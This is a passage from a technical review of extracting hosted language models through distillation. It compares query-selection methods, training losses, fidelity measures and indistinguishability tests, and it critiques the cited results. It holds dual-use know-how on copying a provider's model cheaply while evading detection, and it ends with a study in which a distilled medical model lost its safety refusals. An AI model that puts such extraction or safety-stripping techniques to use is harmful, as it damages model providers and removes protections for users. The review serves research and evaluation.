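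Undertraining is a more likely explanation. A common rule of thumb for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, and the widest student had 1.2. Flat curves are weak evidence that a student has reached its limit, because the learning rate shrank steadily towards the end of these runs, which flattens any model's curve. The researchers extended only the narrowest student's training, to 40,000 steps, and its floor fell by 2.8%. That student had already trained on 27 tokens per parameter, so it was probably much closer to its limit than the wide ones.

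This also casts doubt on how the paper divides the floors. It subtracts 0.586 from every student's floor and attributes the remainder to width, which is 56% of the floor at width 128 and 20% at 512. The subtraction assumes that other causes add the same amount to all five floors, but the students had very different amounts of data for their size. The fit has an R² of 0.993 but rests on only five points, and a plain power law in width, which the paper also reports, fits slightly better. The narrower students also had fewer parameters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of width from that of size.

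A narrow student probably loses fine distinctions rather than broad abilities. Sarkar and Deka tested whether a simple classifier could read six properties of a text, such as whether it was French or legal writing, from the students' hidden vectors. At width 128, the accuracy was within three percentage points of the teacher's. The missing 1.3 nats would then consist of many fine distinctions, which matter more for fidelity than for capability.

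### Shrinking a model for one task

A student that has to do only one task can be much smaller. In their study of task-specific distillation, Ghita and colleagues had Qwen3-32B sort synthetic financial headlines into 35 classes, such as mergers or product recalls. They cut the model down in stages and retrained it after each cut on the original's reasoning and labels, using full logits. The macro F1 score, which averages performance over the classes and has a maximum of 1, measures agreement with the teacher here, because the teacher's own labels served as the correct answers. MMLU, the general knowledge test, measures performance outside the task.

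| Size relative to teacher | Macro F1 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, retrained on its own output | 0.847 | about 82 |
| 73% | 0.774 | 72.0 |
| 50% | 0.768 | 51.4 |
| 31% | 0.754 | 37.3 |
| 16% | 0.770 | 25.5 |
| 5% | 0.643 | 25.0 |

At 16% of its original size, the model sorted headlines about as well as at 73%, but its general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing. The headline F1 scores stayed flat partly because the number of training examples doubled at each stage, reaching 200,000 at 16%. In a separate comparison at half size, students trained this way kept scoring higher as they were given more examples.

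Even the full-size model lost 0.153 when the researchers retrained it on its own output, about twice the loss from shrinking it to 16% of its size. They attribute this to the retraining changing the model's behaviour. Part of the loss may come from the labels, since the training answers came after written reasoning and the test answers did not.

The output format also mattered. Halving the model cut its MMLU score to 40.3. Training it on reasoning and labels together recovered some of the loss, while training it to match the teacher's logits on the label alone lowered the score further. The training material covered only headlines in both cases.

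The experiment used access that an outsider lacks and a dataset of about 2.6 billion tokens, including the prompts. Still, it suggests that the minimum student size depends heavily on the goal. A few billion parameters might be enough for a headline classifier, but a general assistant of that size would lose much of what made the teacher worth copying.

### Starting from a pretrained open model

Five million tokens are far too few to teach a model a language, so copiers start with one that is already trained. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, 400,000 times as many. A copier who downloads such a model gets the benefit of that training without querying the hosted model.

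Extra parameters help little if the student must learn everything from a few million tokens, but in a pretrained model they already encode useful knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen students on the same short solutions, the smallest scored 19.5 and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 59.3. Most of that difference comes from the students' earlier training. A copier on a tight budget therefore has good reason to start with the largest open model that meets the limits on speed and memory.

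The same fact makes it harder to say what the teacher contributed. Li and colleagues compared the students' token rankings before and after training and found that the biggest shifts were in stylistic words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A shift in style adds no mathematical knowledge, but it can still improve results, for instance if "wait" leads a model to check its work. Prior knowledge also affected how much a student could learn. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics gained more from the large teacher than a general model of the same size.

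Bao and colleagues provide the clearest case of a student using knowledge that its teacher lacked. The teacher models had learned to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 77.7% with a teacher of half a billion, and 87.3% with a teacher of its own size. Whenever the teacher was smaller than the student, the student outperformed it. The small teacher can't have supplied all that ability, so it must have worked largely by bringing out what the student could nearly do already.

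Their method is a poor fit for most hosted models, because the teacher has to return the probability of each token the student wrote. It also uses many queries. Ten passes over 14,800 problems, with one answer per problem in each pass, would require the teacher to score 148,000 answers.

Distillation can add new knowledge to a pretrained student when the task depends on conventions that the student could not have learned in pretraining, such as the 35 headline classes. For skills that are common in public training data, the teacher's answers mainly change how the student uses what it has already learned, and they can make its performance worse, as Kajitsuka and colleagues found in mathematics.

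## Choosing the queries and reusing the answers

Someone copying a model on a fixed query budget must still choose which prompts to send and how to train on the replies. Both choices affect how much the student learns, and the choice of prompts matters most when the budget is small.

### Random words and natural text

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) tested whether prompts need to make sense. They copied versions of Google's BERT that had been adapted to single tasks, starting from the same public BERT model but with none of the task's training data. Their prompts were either random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary or real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs. For question answering, they made up each question by picking random words from the passage and adding a word such as "what" at the front.

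The copier sent as many queries as the original model had training examples. The costs are estimates based on Google's prices. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, where the score is F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Original | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
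| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | training failed | 66.8 |

Always giving the more common answer on BoolQ scores 62.1%, so this copy learned little. With 50 times as many queries, which cost about $516, it reached 72.7%.

Natural text had a much larger advantage with fewer queries. With a tenth of the queries, about 6,700, the sentiment copy scored 89.6% using Wikipedia text and 75.9% using random words. That many natural prompts were almost as effective as 67,000 random ones. Training on only the chosen label instead of the probabilities lowered the copies' scores by at most 0.8 points on the three classification tasks.

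Random words worked because the student had already been pretrained on English text. Krishna and colleagues also trained a question-answering model without pretraining. It scored 79.5 when trained on BERT's answers to real SQuAD questions, but 58.9 when trained on its answers to jumbled questions paired with Wikipedia passages. The pretrained copy lost only 4.5 points from the same change. All these teachers output a label or a piece of the passage. A student would probably learn much less from a modern chatbot's replies to strings of random words.

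### Choosing by difficulty and diversity

Some of the nonsense prompts were more useful than others. Krishna and colleagues trained five versions of the SQuAD model that differed only in their random seed. The versions' answers agreed with an average F1 of 90.4 on real questions, but only 53.0 on the Wikipedia prompts. Copies trained on the prompts with the highest agreement did much better than copies trained on the same number of randomly chosen prompts. An outsider can query only one teacher, so they can't use this selection method directly. Agreement among several copies might serve instead, but the researchers left that to future work.

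High agreement identifies prompts that the teacher answers dependably. Selection by difficulty favors prompts the student would get wrong, since the student learns little from an answer it would have given anyway. The hardest prompts may all cover the same narrow topic, so some methods also select for diversity.

BRIDGE, the method of Le and colleagues, combines the two criteria. It uses a local model of about seven billion parameters, which first trains on the correct answers to 10% of the questions. For each remaining question x, the difficulty is −ln p(y*|x), where p(y*|x) is the probability that the local model gives to the correct answer y*. The method then sorts the questions into 16 clusters according to the model's internal vectors, and gives each cluster a share of the query budget based on its size. In each cluster, it picks three questions that are far apart as reference points.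 Every question gets the score

s(x) = α · D(x) + (1 − α) · n(x)

D(x) is the difficulty divided by the highest difficulty of any question. The diversity term, n(x), is the distance to the nearest reference point, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Le and colleagues set α to 0.5 and send the highest-scoring questions in each cluster to the teacher.

In this invented example, the local model gives the correct answer to the hardest question a probability of 0.02, so the highest difficulty is 3.91:

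| Question | Probability of correct answer | D(x) | n(x) | s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and unusual | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Hard and typical | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Hard and unusual | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.8 | 0.69 |

The third question goes to the teacher first. The other two are nearly tied, although the local model can already answer one of them.

Le and colleagues compared this selection with random choice on four-option medical questions, using the same number of queries. These are the percentages of correct answers for the three small students that later learned from the local model:

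| Student | Before training | Random queries | Selected queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-560M | 24.6 | 30.9 | 31.2 |
| OPT-350M | 23.9 | 29.0 | 33.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 25.4 | 23.5 | 35.6 |

Selection helped by 5.5 points on average, but by 12.1 points for Pythia and only 0.3 for BLOOMZ. Under each condition, all three students learned from the same local model, so such uneven gains suggest that unstable training explains part of the difference. Le and colleagues also state that weighting difficulty and diversity equally works better than using either alone, but the results they cite don't support this claim because they compare only the full method with random choice.

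### New prompts or repeated ones

A copier can also send the same prompt several times and collect different answers. Simple statistics favour new prompts. Suppose a copier spends Q queries on m prompts with r answers each, so that Q = m · r. Each answer pushes the student's weights in a slightly different direction, and training follows the average. If the direction varies between prompts with variance B, and between answers to the same prompt with variance A, the variance of the average is

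B/m + A/(m · r) = (r · B + A)/Q

The variance is lowest when r is 1. If A and B are equal, asking for four answers per prompt raises the variance from 2/Q to 5/Q, so the copier would need 2.5 times as many queries for the same precision.

Repeating a prompt makes more sense when the copier can check the answers and the problem is hard. If the teacher solves a problem 30% of the time, four attempts produce at least one correct solution 76% of the time. But one attempt at each of four equally hard problems would solve 1.2 of them on average. Repetition is worthwhile mainly when the copier has run out of good prompts, or when solutions to the hardest problems are especially valuable. BRIDGE and the larger studies described below collect only one answer per prompt, so their results do not show whether repeating prompts is better than using new ones.

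### Teaching through an intermediate model

BRIDGE's local model is also the student's teacher. GPT-4 answers each selected question once, with its reasoning, and the local model trains on these responses. The local model then writes reasoning and answers for the whole dataset, including the questions that were never sent to GPT-4, without querying GPT-4 again. The small student trains first on 15,000 general instruction-response pairs from a public dataset, and then on the local model's output.

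Le and colleagues used two intermediate models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and tested the students on medical codes, professional law and classifying central bank statements as hawkish, dovish or neutral. The scores are averages over the three tasks. The directly distilled students learned from GPT-4's answers without an intermediate model.

| Student | Before training | Direct distillation | Through Qwen | Through Mistral |
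|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-560M | 24.2 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 31.6 |
| OPT-350M | 23.9 | 26.8 | 33.8 | 31.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 26.9 | 26.4 | 33.1 | 34.0 |

The students' relative gains range from 23% to 42% in the table, which is closer to the introduction's 23–41% than to the abstract's 28–41%. Because the starting scores were very low, these gains amount to only 6 to 10 percentage points. Random guessing would average about 28% on these tasks, and GPT-4 scored 84.3%.

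The abstract also mentions using 3–5% of the data, but these results come from using 10%. With 5%, the students averaged 30.3% on the medical questions, compared with 27.1% for direct distillation on the full dataset. The number of queries is unclear. Le and colleagues refer to datasets of 10,000 examples, which would make 10% about 1,000 queries. But they list only about 1,500 examples for law and 1,000 for central bank statements, which would make it about 150 and 100.

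The intermediate model, Qwen, learned far more than the students it taught. Its score on the medical questions rose from 58.0% to 86.1%, while the students reached 31% to 36%. Anyone who can run a seven-billion-parameter model would do much better to keep the intermediate model and skip the small student.

The general instruction training may explain why BRIDGE's students scored higher than the directly distilled ones. Without it, BRIDGE's students averaged 27.1% on the medical questions, the same as the directly distilled students. Le and colleagues do not mention giving the directly distilled students this training. If those students had none, the intermediate model saved 90% of the queries but may not have made the students any better. The individual scores in this test are unreliable because the paper assigns the same three final scores to different students elsewhere, but this does not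 affect the average.

Some of the students' gains also come from the intermediate model rather than GPT-4. On the law questions, students averaged 28.5% when the intermediate model had three billion parameters, 31.8% with seven billion and 34.9% with 14 billion. Replacing GPT-4 with Gemini 2.5 or DeepSeek-V3 changed the average by at most 0.6 points, although the three teachers were about equally good at law. A larger intermediate model starts with more knowledge and can probably learn more from the same answers.

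GPT-4's answers did make a difference. When Le and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the correct law answers alone, its score rose from 52.0% to 53.2%. Training it on GPT-4's reasoning for a tenth of the data raised the score to 65.8%. The two training sets differ in both source and form, since the correct answers came with no reasoning. A better control would be to train Qwen on its own written reasoning wherever it reached the correct answer, which would require no queries to GPT-4.

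BRIDGE can compute a question's difficulty only if the correct answer is known. This works for benchmarks but not for most open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. Le and colleagues suggest using the local model's uncertainty instead, but they have not tested it. This measure would miss questions that the model answers confidently but incorrectly.

### Writing new questions from earlier answers

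A copier without a labelled dataset can generate questions from the teacher's earlier answers. QEDKS, the method in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), starts with a small, varied set of questions about a specialised field. It finds the important entities in that field, such as a drug or a financial product, then queries the teacher about what they are, what they do and how they are composed. The student trains on the answers, and its errors and uncertainty determine the next questions. The method resembles selection by difficulty, but it generates questions instead of picking them from a list. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in medicine and finance, with significantly fewer queries.

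*MapSteal* (2026) describes a related procedure that splits a fixed budget among several starting questions and develops follow-ups from each answer and explanation. Such methods remove the limit on distinct prompts, but the student can only be as accurate as the teacher because it has no independent answers to check against. Generated questions can also stand out from ordinary traffic, making them easier for a provider to detect.

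### Comparing the teacher's answers with the student's own

Plain imitation trains the student only on good answers, never on its own typical mistakes, so an early error can lead to more when the student later generates text by itself. Three methods address this by having the student attempt each prompt and comparing the attempt with the teacher's answer. The attempts run on the copier's own hardware, so they use no queries.

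LoRD, from Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, uses the teacher's text to rank two of the student's own attempts. As the student trains, the method checks which attempt has gained more probability since the previous round. It treats that attempt, y⁺, as the better one and the other, y⁻, as the worse. With y_T as the teacher's answer and P as the student's probability for a whole answer, the loss before a final rescaling is

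L = −[ln P(y⁺) − ln P(y⁻)] − clip[ln P(y_T) − ln P(y⁻)]

The first term makes the better attempt more likely than the worse one. The second does the same for the teacher's answer, within a limit that keeps training stable. If the better attempt is still poor, the teacher's answer replaces it. Liang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B to copy GPT-3.5-turbo, repeating each training run five times. With 64 queries on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, LoRD raised the student's accuracy from 62.2% to 78.5%, compared with 76.0% for plain imitation and 82.8% for the teacher. With 16 queries on Finnish–English translation, LoRD scored 19.6 BLEU and imitation scored 17.3. The two methods were about equal on summarization.

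Most of that improvement cannot be new knowledge, because 16 translations are too few to teach a model Finnish. The student probably learned what kind of answer the task called for. Liang and colleagues also report that LoRD needs 87% fewer queries than imitation on PIQA, but that figure comes from one task and compares the points at which each method stopped improving. With students of under one billion parameters, LoRD sometimes did worse than imitation, perhaps because neither of the student's attempts was good enough to learn from.

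GAD trains a second model to judge the student. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, started with 200,000 prompts from real chatbot users and one GPT-5-Chat answer to each. The judge, called a discriminator, starts as a copy of the student and gives each answer a score D. It trains to minimise

−ln σ(D(y_T) − D(y_S))

where y_S is the student's answer and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.693, and if the teacher's scores two points higher, it is 0.127. The student uses reinforcement learning to write answers that the discriminator scores highly, while the discriminator keeps learning to tell the two apart. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 steps by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With GAD, a Qwen student of 14 billion parameters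 improved from 50.0 to 52.1 on a scale where GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7, while imitation raised it only to 50.6.

The third method, *SODA*, replaces the discriminator with a fixed set of the student's mistakes. Before any training, the student answers every prompt once. After a period of plain imitation, it trains on pairs in which the teacher's answer is the preferred one and its own old answer is the rejected one. The loss is

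L = −ln σ(β · (Δ_T − Δ_S))

Δ_T is the change in the log-probability of the teacher's answer since the imitation stage, Δ_S is the same change for the student's old answer, and β is 0.1. The student lowers the loss by making the teacher's answer more likely relative to its own old answer. Training took about four hours on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 40 hours for GAD. Using a different model's answers as the rejected ones worked less well, which supports the idea that a student benefits most from seeing its own errors.

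These are the scores on held-out chatbot prompts:

| Student | Before training | Imitation | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Across four test sets, SODA beat GAD in 14 of 16 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. Its average advantage was 0.9 points. The GAD scores come from the earlier paper rather than a new run.

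The scale makes the students look closer to GPT-5-Chat than they probably are. GPT-4o grades the student's answer and its own answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the student's grade as a percentage of the total. If GPT-4o's own answer gets an 8, a score of 44.0 means a grade of about 6.3 for the student, and 51.8 means about 8.6. An eight-billion-parameter student that matches GPT-5-Chat's score does as well on everyday prompts, as graded by GPT-4o, but may still be far behind on hard problems.

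The GAD and SODA results are also weak evidence about small budgets. SODA used about 192,000 teacher answers from the dataset that GAD's developers had published. Both methods outperformed imitation when trained on a large collection of answers, but they might not reach the same quality with fewer. When Liu and colleagues limited every method to 1,000 queries, SODA was about as accurate as plain imitation, while GAD and LoRD did worse.

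## How faithful the copies are

Researchers have several ways to measure fidelity, and a copy that looks close by one measure can look distant by another.

### Five measures and what they miss

Answer agreement is the share of prompts on which teacher and student rank the same answer first. KL divergence compares the probabilities they assign to all answers. Text similarity compares their written responses, and hidden-state similarity compares their internal vectors. A human or automatic judge can also try to tell which model wrote a response.

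| Measure | What it needs from the teacher | A difference it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | Answers to questions with fixed options | Different probabilities behind the same top answer |
| KL divergence | Probabilities | One decisive token among hundreds of easy ones |
| Text similarity | Text | A wrong dose in an otherwise matching answer |
| Hidden-state similarity | Weights | Different outputs from similar vectors |
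| Judge | Text | Anything the judge is too weak to notice |

In the earlier example of the vet, both models put "cat" first, so they agree on the top answer, although the KL divergence is 0.203 nats. Models can also disagree on the top answer when the divergence is much smaller. If the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49% and the student gives them 49% and 51%, the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats.

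High agreement doesn't prove copying either. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, point out that two unrelated models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of questions, because they can get at most 30% wrong between them. They therefore train a second student in the same way on a different teacher, and count as copying only the extent to which the first student agrees with its teacher more often than the second student does. The studies of language models below either compare the student with itself before training, which is a weaker control, or use no control.

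### Telling the two models apart

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, adapts a test from cryptography. A challenger secretly picks the teacher or the student at random. An adversary sends prompts, reads the answers and guesses which model wrote them. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the adversary's advantage is

Adv = |P(correct guess) − ½|

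The student is (ε, q, t, A)-indistinguishable from the teacher if no adversary in the class A, using at most q queries and t units of computation, can tell the two apart with an advantage above ε. The claim applies only to a stated distribution of prompts. No experiment can try every adversary, so Hasan reports results for a few.

The teachers were Qwen and Llama models with three billion parameters, and the students from the same families had 0.5 and one billion parameters. Hasan built 5,000 prompts from templates in ten categories, such as coding, summarising and safety-sensitive questions, and used 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Training changed only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. Two small classifiers, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, learned to label each response as the teacher's or the student's. For Qwen, a Llama model with three billion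 parameters also compared both responses to a prompt and tried to identify the teacher's.

| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.788 | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| DistilBERT, correct | 77.8% | 59.8% | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| RoBERTa, correct | 58.4% | 55.3% | 65.7% | 49.9% |
| Llama judge, correct | 65.8% | 58.1% | not tested | not tested |

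Training made both students harder to identify. In the abstract, Hasan emphasizes the judge, whose advantage fell from 0.158 to 0.081, but the definition uses the strongest adversary, which for Qwen was DistilBERT. Its advantage fell from 0.278 to 0.098. RoBERTa did far worse on the same responses, and its accuracy on the untrained Qwen student varied widely between runs. With RoBERTa alone, the untrained student would have looked like a fairly good copy.

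The judge's figures leave out many pairs. Hasan showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders and kept only the pairs where it chose the same response twice, which left 64% of pairs before training and 53% after. A judge that guessed at random would choose the same response twice for about half the pairs.

These accuracies are also for single responses, while a real adversary could collect many, so even a small advantage per response could make the model easy to identify. If DistilBERT's errors were independent and equally common for both models, a majority vote over 100 responses would identify the trained Qwen student about 98% of the time.

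The judge did best on prompts about style and format, noisy or reworded prompts, technical questions and coding. It was close to guessing on summaries and general questions. A student in the same family as its teacher starts with an advantage, since the similarity was already about 0.8 before training. A student from another company would probably start further away.

### Students that could match their teachers but do not

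Stanton and colleagues ruled out limited capacity as the main cause of unfaithful copies in their experiments. They gave image classifiers students of exactly the same design, so a perfect copy was possible. With LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images once it had enough training examples. Agreement stayed below 80% for ResNet-56, a deeper network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, even with the largest training set.

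Adding training examples raised the student's agreement with the teacher on new images but made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the training images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many ways to vary the images raised test agreement to 86%. Students that had learned from a different teacher often agreed with this one nearly as much as its own students did.

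The researchers traced the problem to optimisation, using a smaller network, ResNet-20. The student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after the usual 300 passes over the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. The researchers then started students from weights partway between random values and the teacher's final weights. Students that started up to 25% of the way to the teacher's weights still reached a poor solution, but those that started 37.5% of the way reached almost 100% agreement.

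Starting the student from the weights the teacher had before training did not help. Test agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from unrelated random weights, and the KL divergence was the same to within 0.002 nats. Yet hidden-state similarity rose slightly at all three stages of the network measured, for example from 0.925 to 0.937. Hidden states can therefore become more similar without the outputs doing so, which is another reason to doubt that the cosine similarities Gharami and colleagues reported show a faithful copy.

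Students that copied their teachers imperfectly were sometimes better classifiers. When teacher and student had the same design, the student could be more accurate than the teacher, which would be impossible for a perfect copy. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) also found that accuracy gains didn't track agreement with the teacher in four other pairs of ResNet models. Agreement was about the same in all four pairs, but distillation made only some of the students more accurate. Students trained on the teacher's internal features also matched its output probabilities more closely than students trained on its logits.

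Language models differ because their students rarely start from random weights. An experiment by Nie and colleagues fits the finding about starting points. Their student started as the same base model they had used to make the teacher, and training it on full logits removed almost all of the KL divergence between the two. Outsiders seldom have access to a hosted model's base model.

### Copying style and copying knowledge

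*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) is the best-known warning about copied chatbots. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations users posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

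The students learned to imitate ChatGPT's writing style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, the student trained on the most data 81%, and ChatGPT, sampled a second time, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. However, training on these conversations did not improve scores on tests of knowledge and programming, and some scores fell.

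Training on a narrow subject worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia. ChatGPT itself scored 31% on the test.

| Student | Before training | Broad conversations | 6,000 targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

The targeted examples closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller student and 64% for the larger one. Part of this contrast may come from format. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, which favours a student trained to reply in a few words over one trained to reply in full paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict between the conversational style and the benchmarks.

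Later work has extended what a student can copy, but limits remain. Nie and colleagues transferred almost all of a teacher's added skill in mathematics by training a student on worked solutions, and Zhang and colleagues sharply raised a Qwen student's JEEBench score by training it on DeepSeek R1's full reasoning. Both used stronger students than the first LLaMA models and text that showed the working. But both trained and tested on similar kinds of problems, so their results support the 2023 result on narrow copying more than they contradict the one on broad copying.

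Raters can also still give high grades to a confident, well-organised answer whose facts are wrong. In 2023, GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers', and the high scores for students of GPT-5-Chat come from GPT-4o's grades on everyday prompts.

### Six methods with 1,000 queries

The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues compares six copying methods. All six use the same 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher, the same eight-billion-parameter Llama student and a budget of 1,000 queries. The table lists two of the six test tasks separately. Text similarity is BERTScore F1 minus a baseline, so it can fall below zero. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences that repeat an earlier one in the same response.

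| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | Average accuracy | Text similarity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 58.6% | 84.8% | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 63.4% | 77.5% | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| SODA | 58.5% | 85.1% | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| QEDKS | 58.5% | 84.1% | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 46.4% | 84.5% | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 35.1% | 86.1% | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

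No method is best on every measure. The three highest averages differ by 0.07 points, and each has a standard error of about 0.5 from the limited number of test questions alone. QEDKS produced the student that writes most like the teacher, but its accuracy is two points lower.

GAD has the lowest score on general knowledge (MMLU) and the highest on school mathematics (GSM8K). On MMLU, the researchers compare the probabilities that the student gives to the four options, while on GSM8K the student writes out a solution. GAD and LoRD may therefore have disturbed the probabilities of the options more than the student's knowledge. GAD's students also repeat themselves heavily on open-ended prompts, which neither test detects.

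Differences of two or three points may not mean much. For a separate test of rewritten answers, Liu and colleagues trained another SeqKD student with the same pair of models and the same budget. It scored 58.29%, compared with 61.10% for the first student, and its text similarity was 0.374, compared with 0.337. The paper does not explain the difference.

### What the student could do before training

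The benchmark gives no scores for the Llama student before training, in the main text or the appendix, so the amount each method copied is unknown. Three other results suggest it was small.

The SeqKD student trained on 100 queries scored 60.70%. SeqKD updates the weights once per 32 answers and goes through the data once, so this student received about three small updates and must be almost the same as the untrained one. With 1,000 queries, accuracy was only 0.4 points higher and text similarity was slightly lower.

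In the clean baselines for the paper's defence tests, the teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the student was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model without instruction tuning. After 1,000 queries with SeqKD, the student's text similarity was −0.019. The Llama student scored 0.337, probably mostly because Meta had already instruction-tuned it.

The same Qwen models also answered 508 multiple-choice questions, which allows a comparison with the untrained student:

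| Seven-billion-parameter Qwen model | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|
| Before training | 27.8% |
| After SeqKD | 25.2% |
| After SODA | 25.4% |
| After QEDKS | 46.7% |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 70.5% |

Two of the three methods did not raise agreement with the teacher. QEDKS raised it by 19 points, but the version that Qwen's developers had tuned without any of these queries agreed with the teacher far more than any copy did. Agreement with a teacher can come from shared origins or general ability, and Stanton and colleagues use a second student to address this problem.

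### More queries, worse copies

Liu and colleagues then varied the number of queries for four of the methods.

| Method | Measure | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Accuracy | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% |
| | Text similarity | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| | Repetition | 0.121 | 0.124 | 0.464 |
| SODA | Accuracy | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% |
| | Text similarity | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
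| | Repetition | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.406 |
| Model Leeching | Accuracy | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% |
| | Text similarity | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| | Repetition | 0.122 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| QEDKS | Accuracy | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% |
| | Text similarity | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| | Repetition | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.123 |

Using a hundred times as many queries raised accuracy only for SODA, by 0.6 points. Model Leeching's similarity fell because it trains the student on bare answers, so the student writes less like a chatbot as it sees more of them.

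The collapse of SeqKD and SODA at 10,000 queries is harder to explain, because both train on complete answers from the teacher. Training settings are a likely cause. Liu and colleagues did not tune the adapters separately for each budget, kept the final version of each student without checking earlier ones, and reported one run per setting. SODA starts from the SeqKD student, so a fault in SeqKD would carry over to it.

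Too much training can't be the whole explanation. QEDKS used a learning rate ten times as high as SeqKD's and about four times as many updates, but its student did not start repeating itself. The cause may be the shared pool of prompts and answers, or their formatting. For example, a student that learned the wrong end-of-answer marker would keep writing after completing its answer. The paper doesn't report response lengths, which would help test this.

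In Hasan's experiments, by contrast, the Qwen student's similarity to its teacher rose from 0.788 before training to 0.834 with 500 queries and 0.863 with 4,000. The first 500 queries produced about 60% of that gain. Choosing the prompts on which teacher and student disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random within each category. More queries can improve fidelity, with diminishing returns, and the losses at 10,000 queries probably reflect one training set-up more than copying in general.

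### Refusals

Some of the teacher's behaviour may never appear in the answers a copier collects. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, sent 48,000 ordinary medical questions to Meditron-7B, an open medical model that they treated as a hosted one. They trained adapters for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 25,000 of the answers. Training took 16 GPU-hours and, by their estimate, cost about $12.

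They then tested all three models on 50 harmful medical requests, about subjects such as self-harm and drug misuse, and on 5,000 requests that another model generated by rewording such prompts. A separate model, Llama Guard, labelled each response safe or unsafe.

| Result | Teacher | Llama before training | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered instead of refusing, 50 requests | 14% | 78% | 94% |
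| Unsafe responses, 50 requests | 66% | 46% | 86% |
| Unsafe responses, 5,000 requests | 48.9% | 47.7% | 65.3% |

The student was less safe than its teacher and less safe than it had been before training. Unsafe responses rose less on the larger test than on the 50 requests, and the larger test's 5,000 prompts are not independent because they include about 100 variants of each original request.

Llama Guard's unsafe labels for the teacher are questionable. The teacher answered only seven of the 50 requests, but Llama Guard labelled 33 of its responses unsafe, so at least 26 of those labels went to responses the researchers had counted as refusals. The refusal rates also fit poorly with the paper's claim that copying strips out safety. The Llama model already answered 39 of the 50 requests before training, and the student answered 47. Most of the gap between student and teacher therefore existed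 before training, and the training data contained nothing that would close it.

The experiment also lacks a student trained on the same questions with answers from another source. Meditron's answers may have made its student less safe, or any training on medical questions may have had the same effect.

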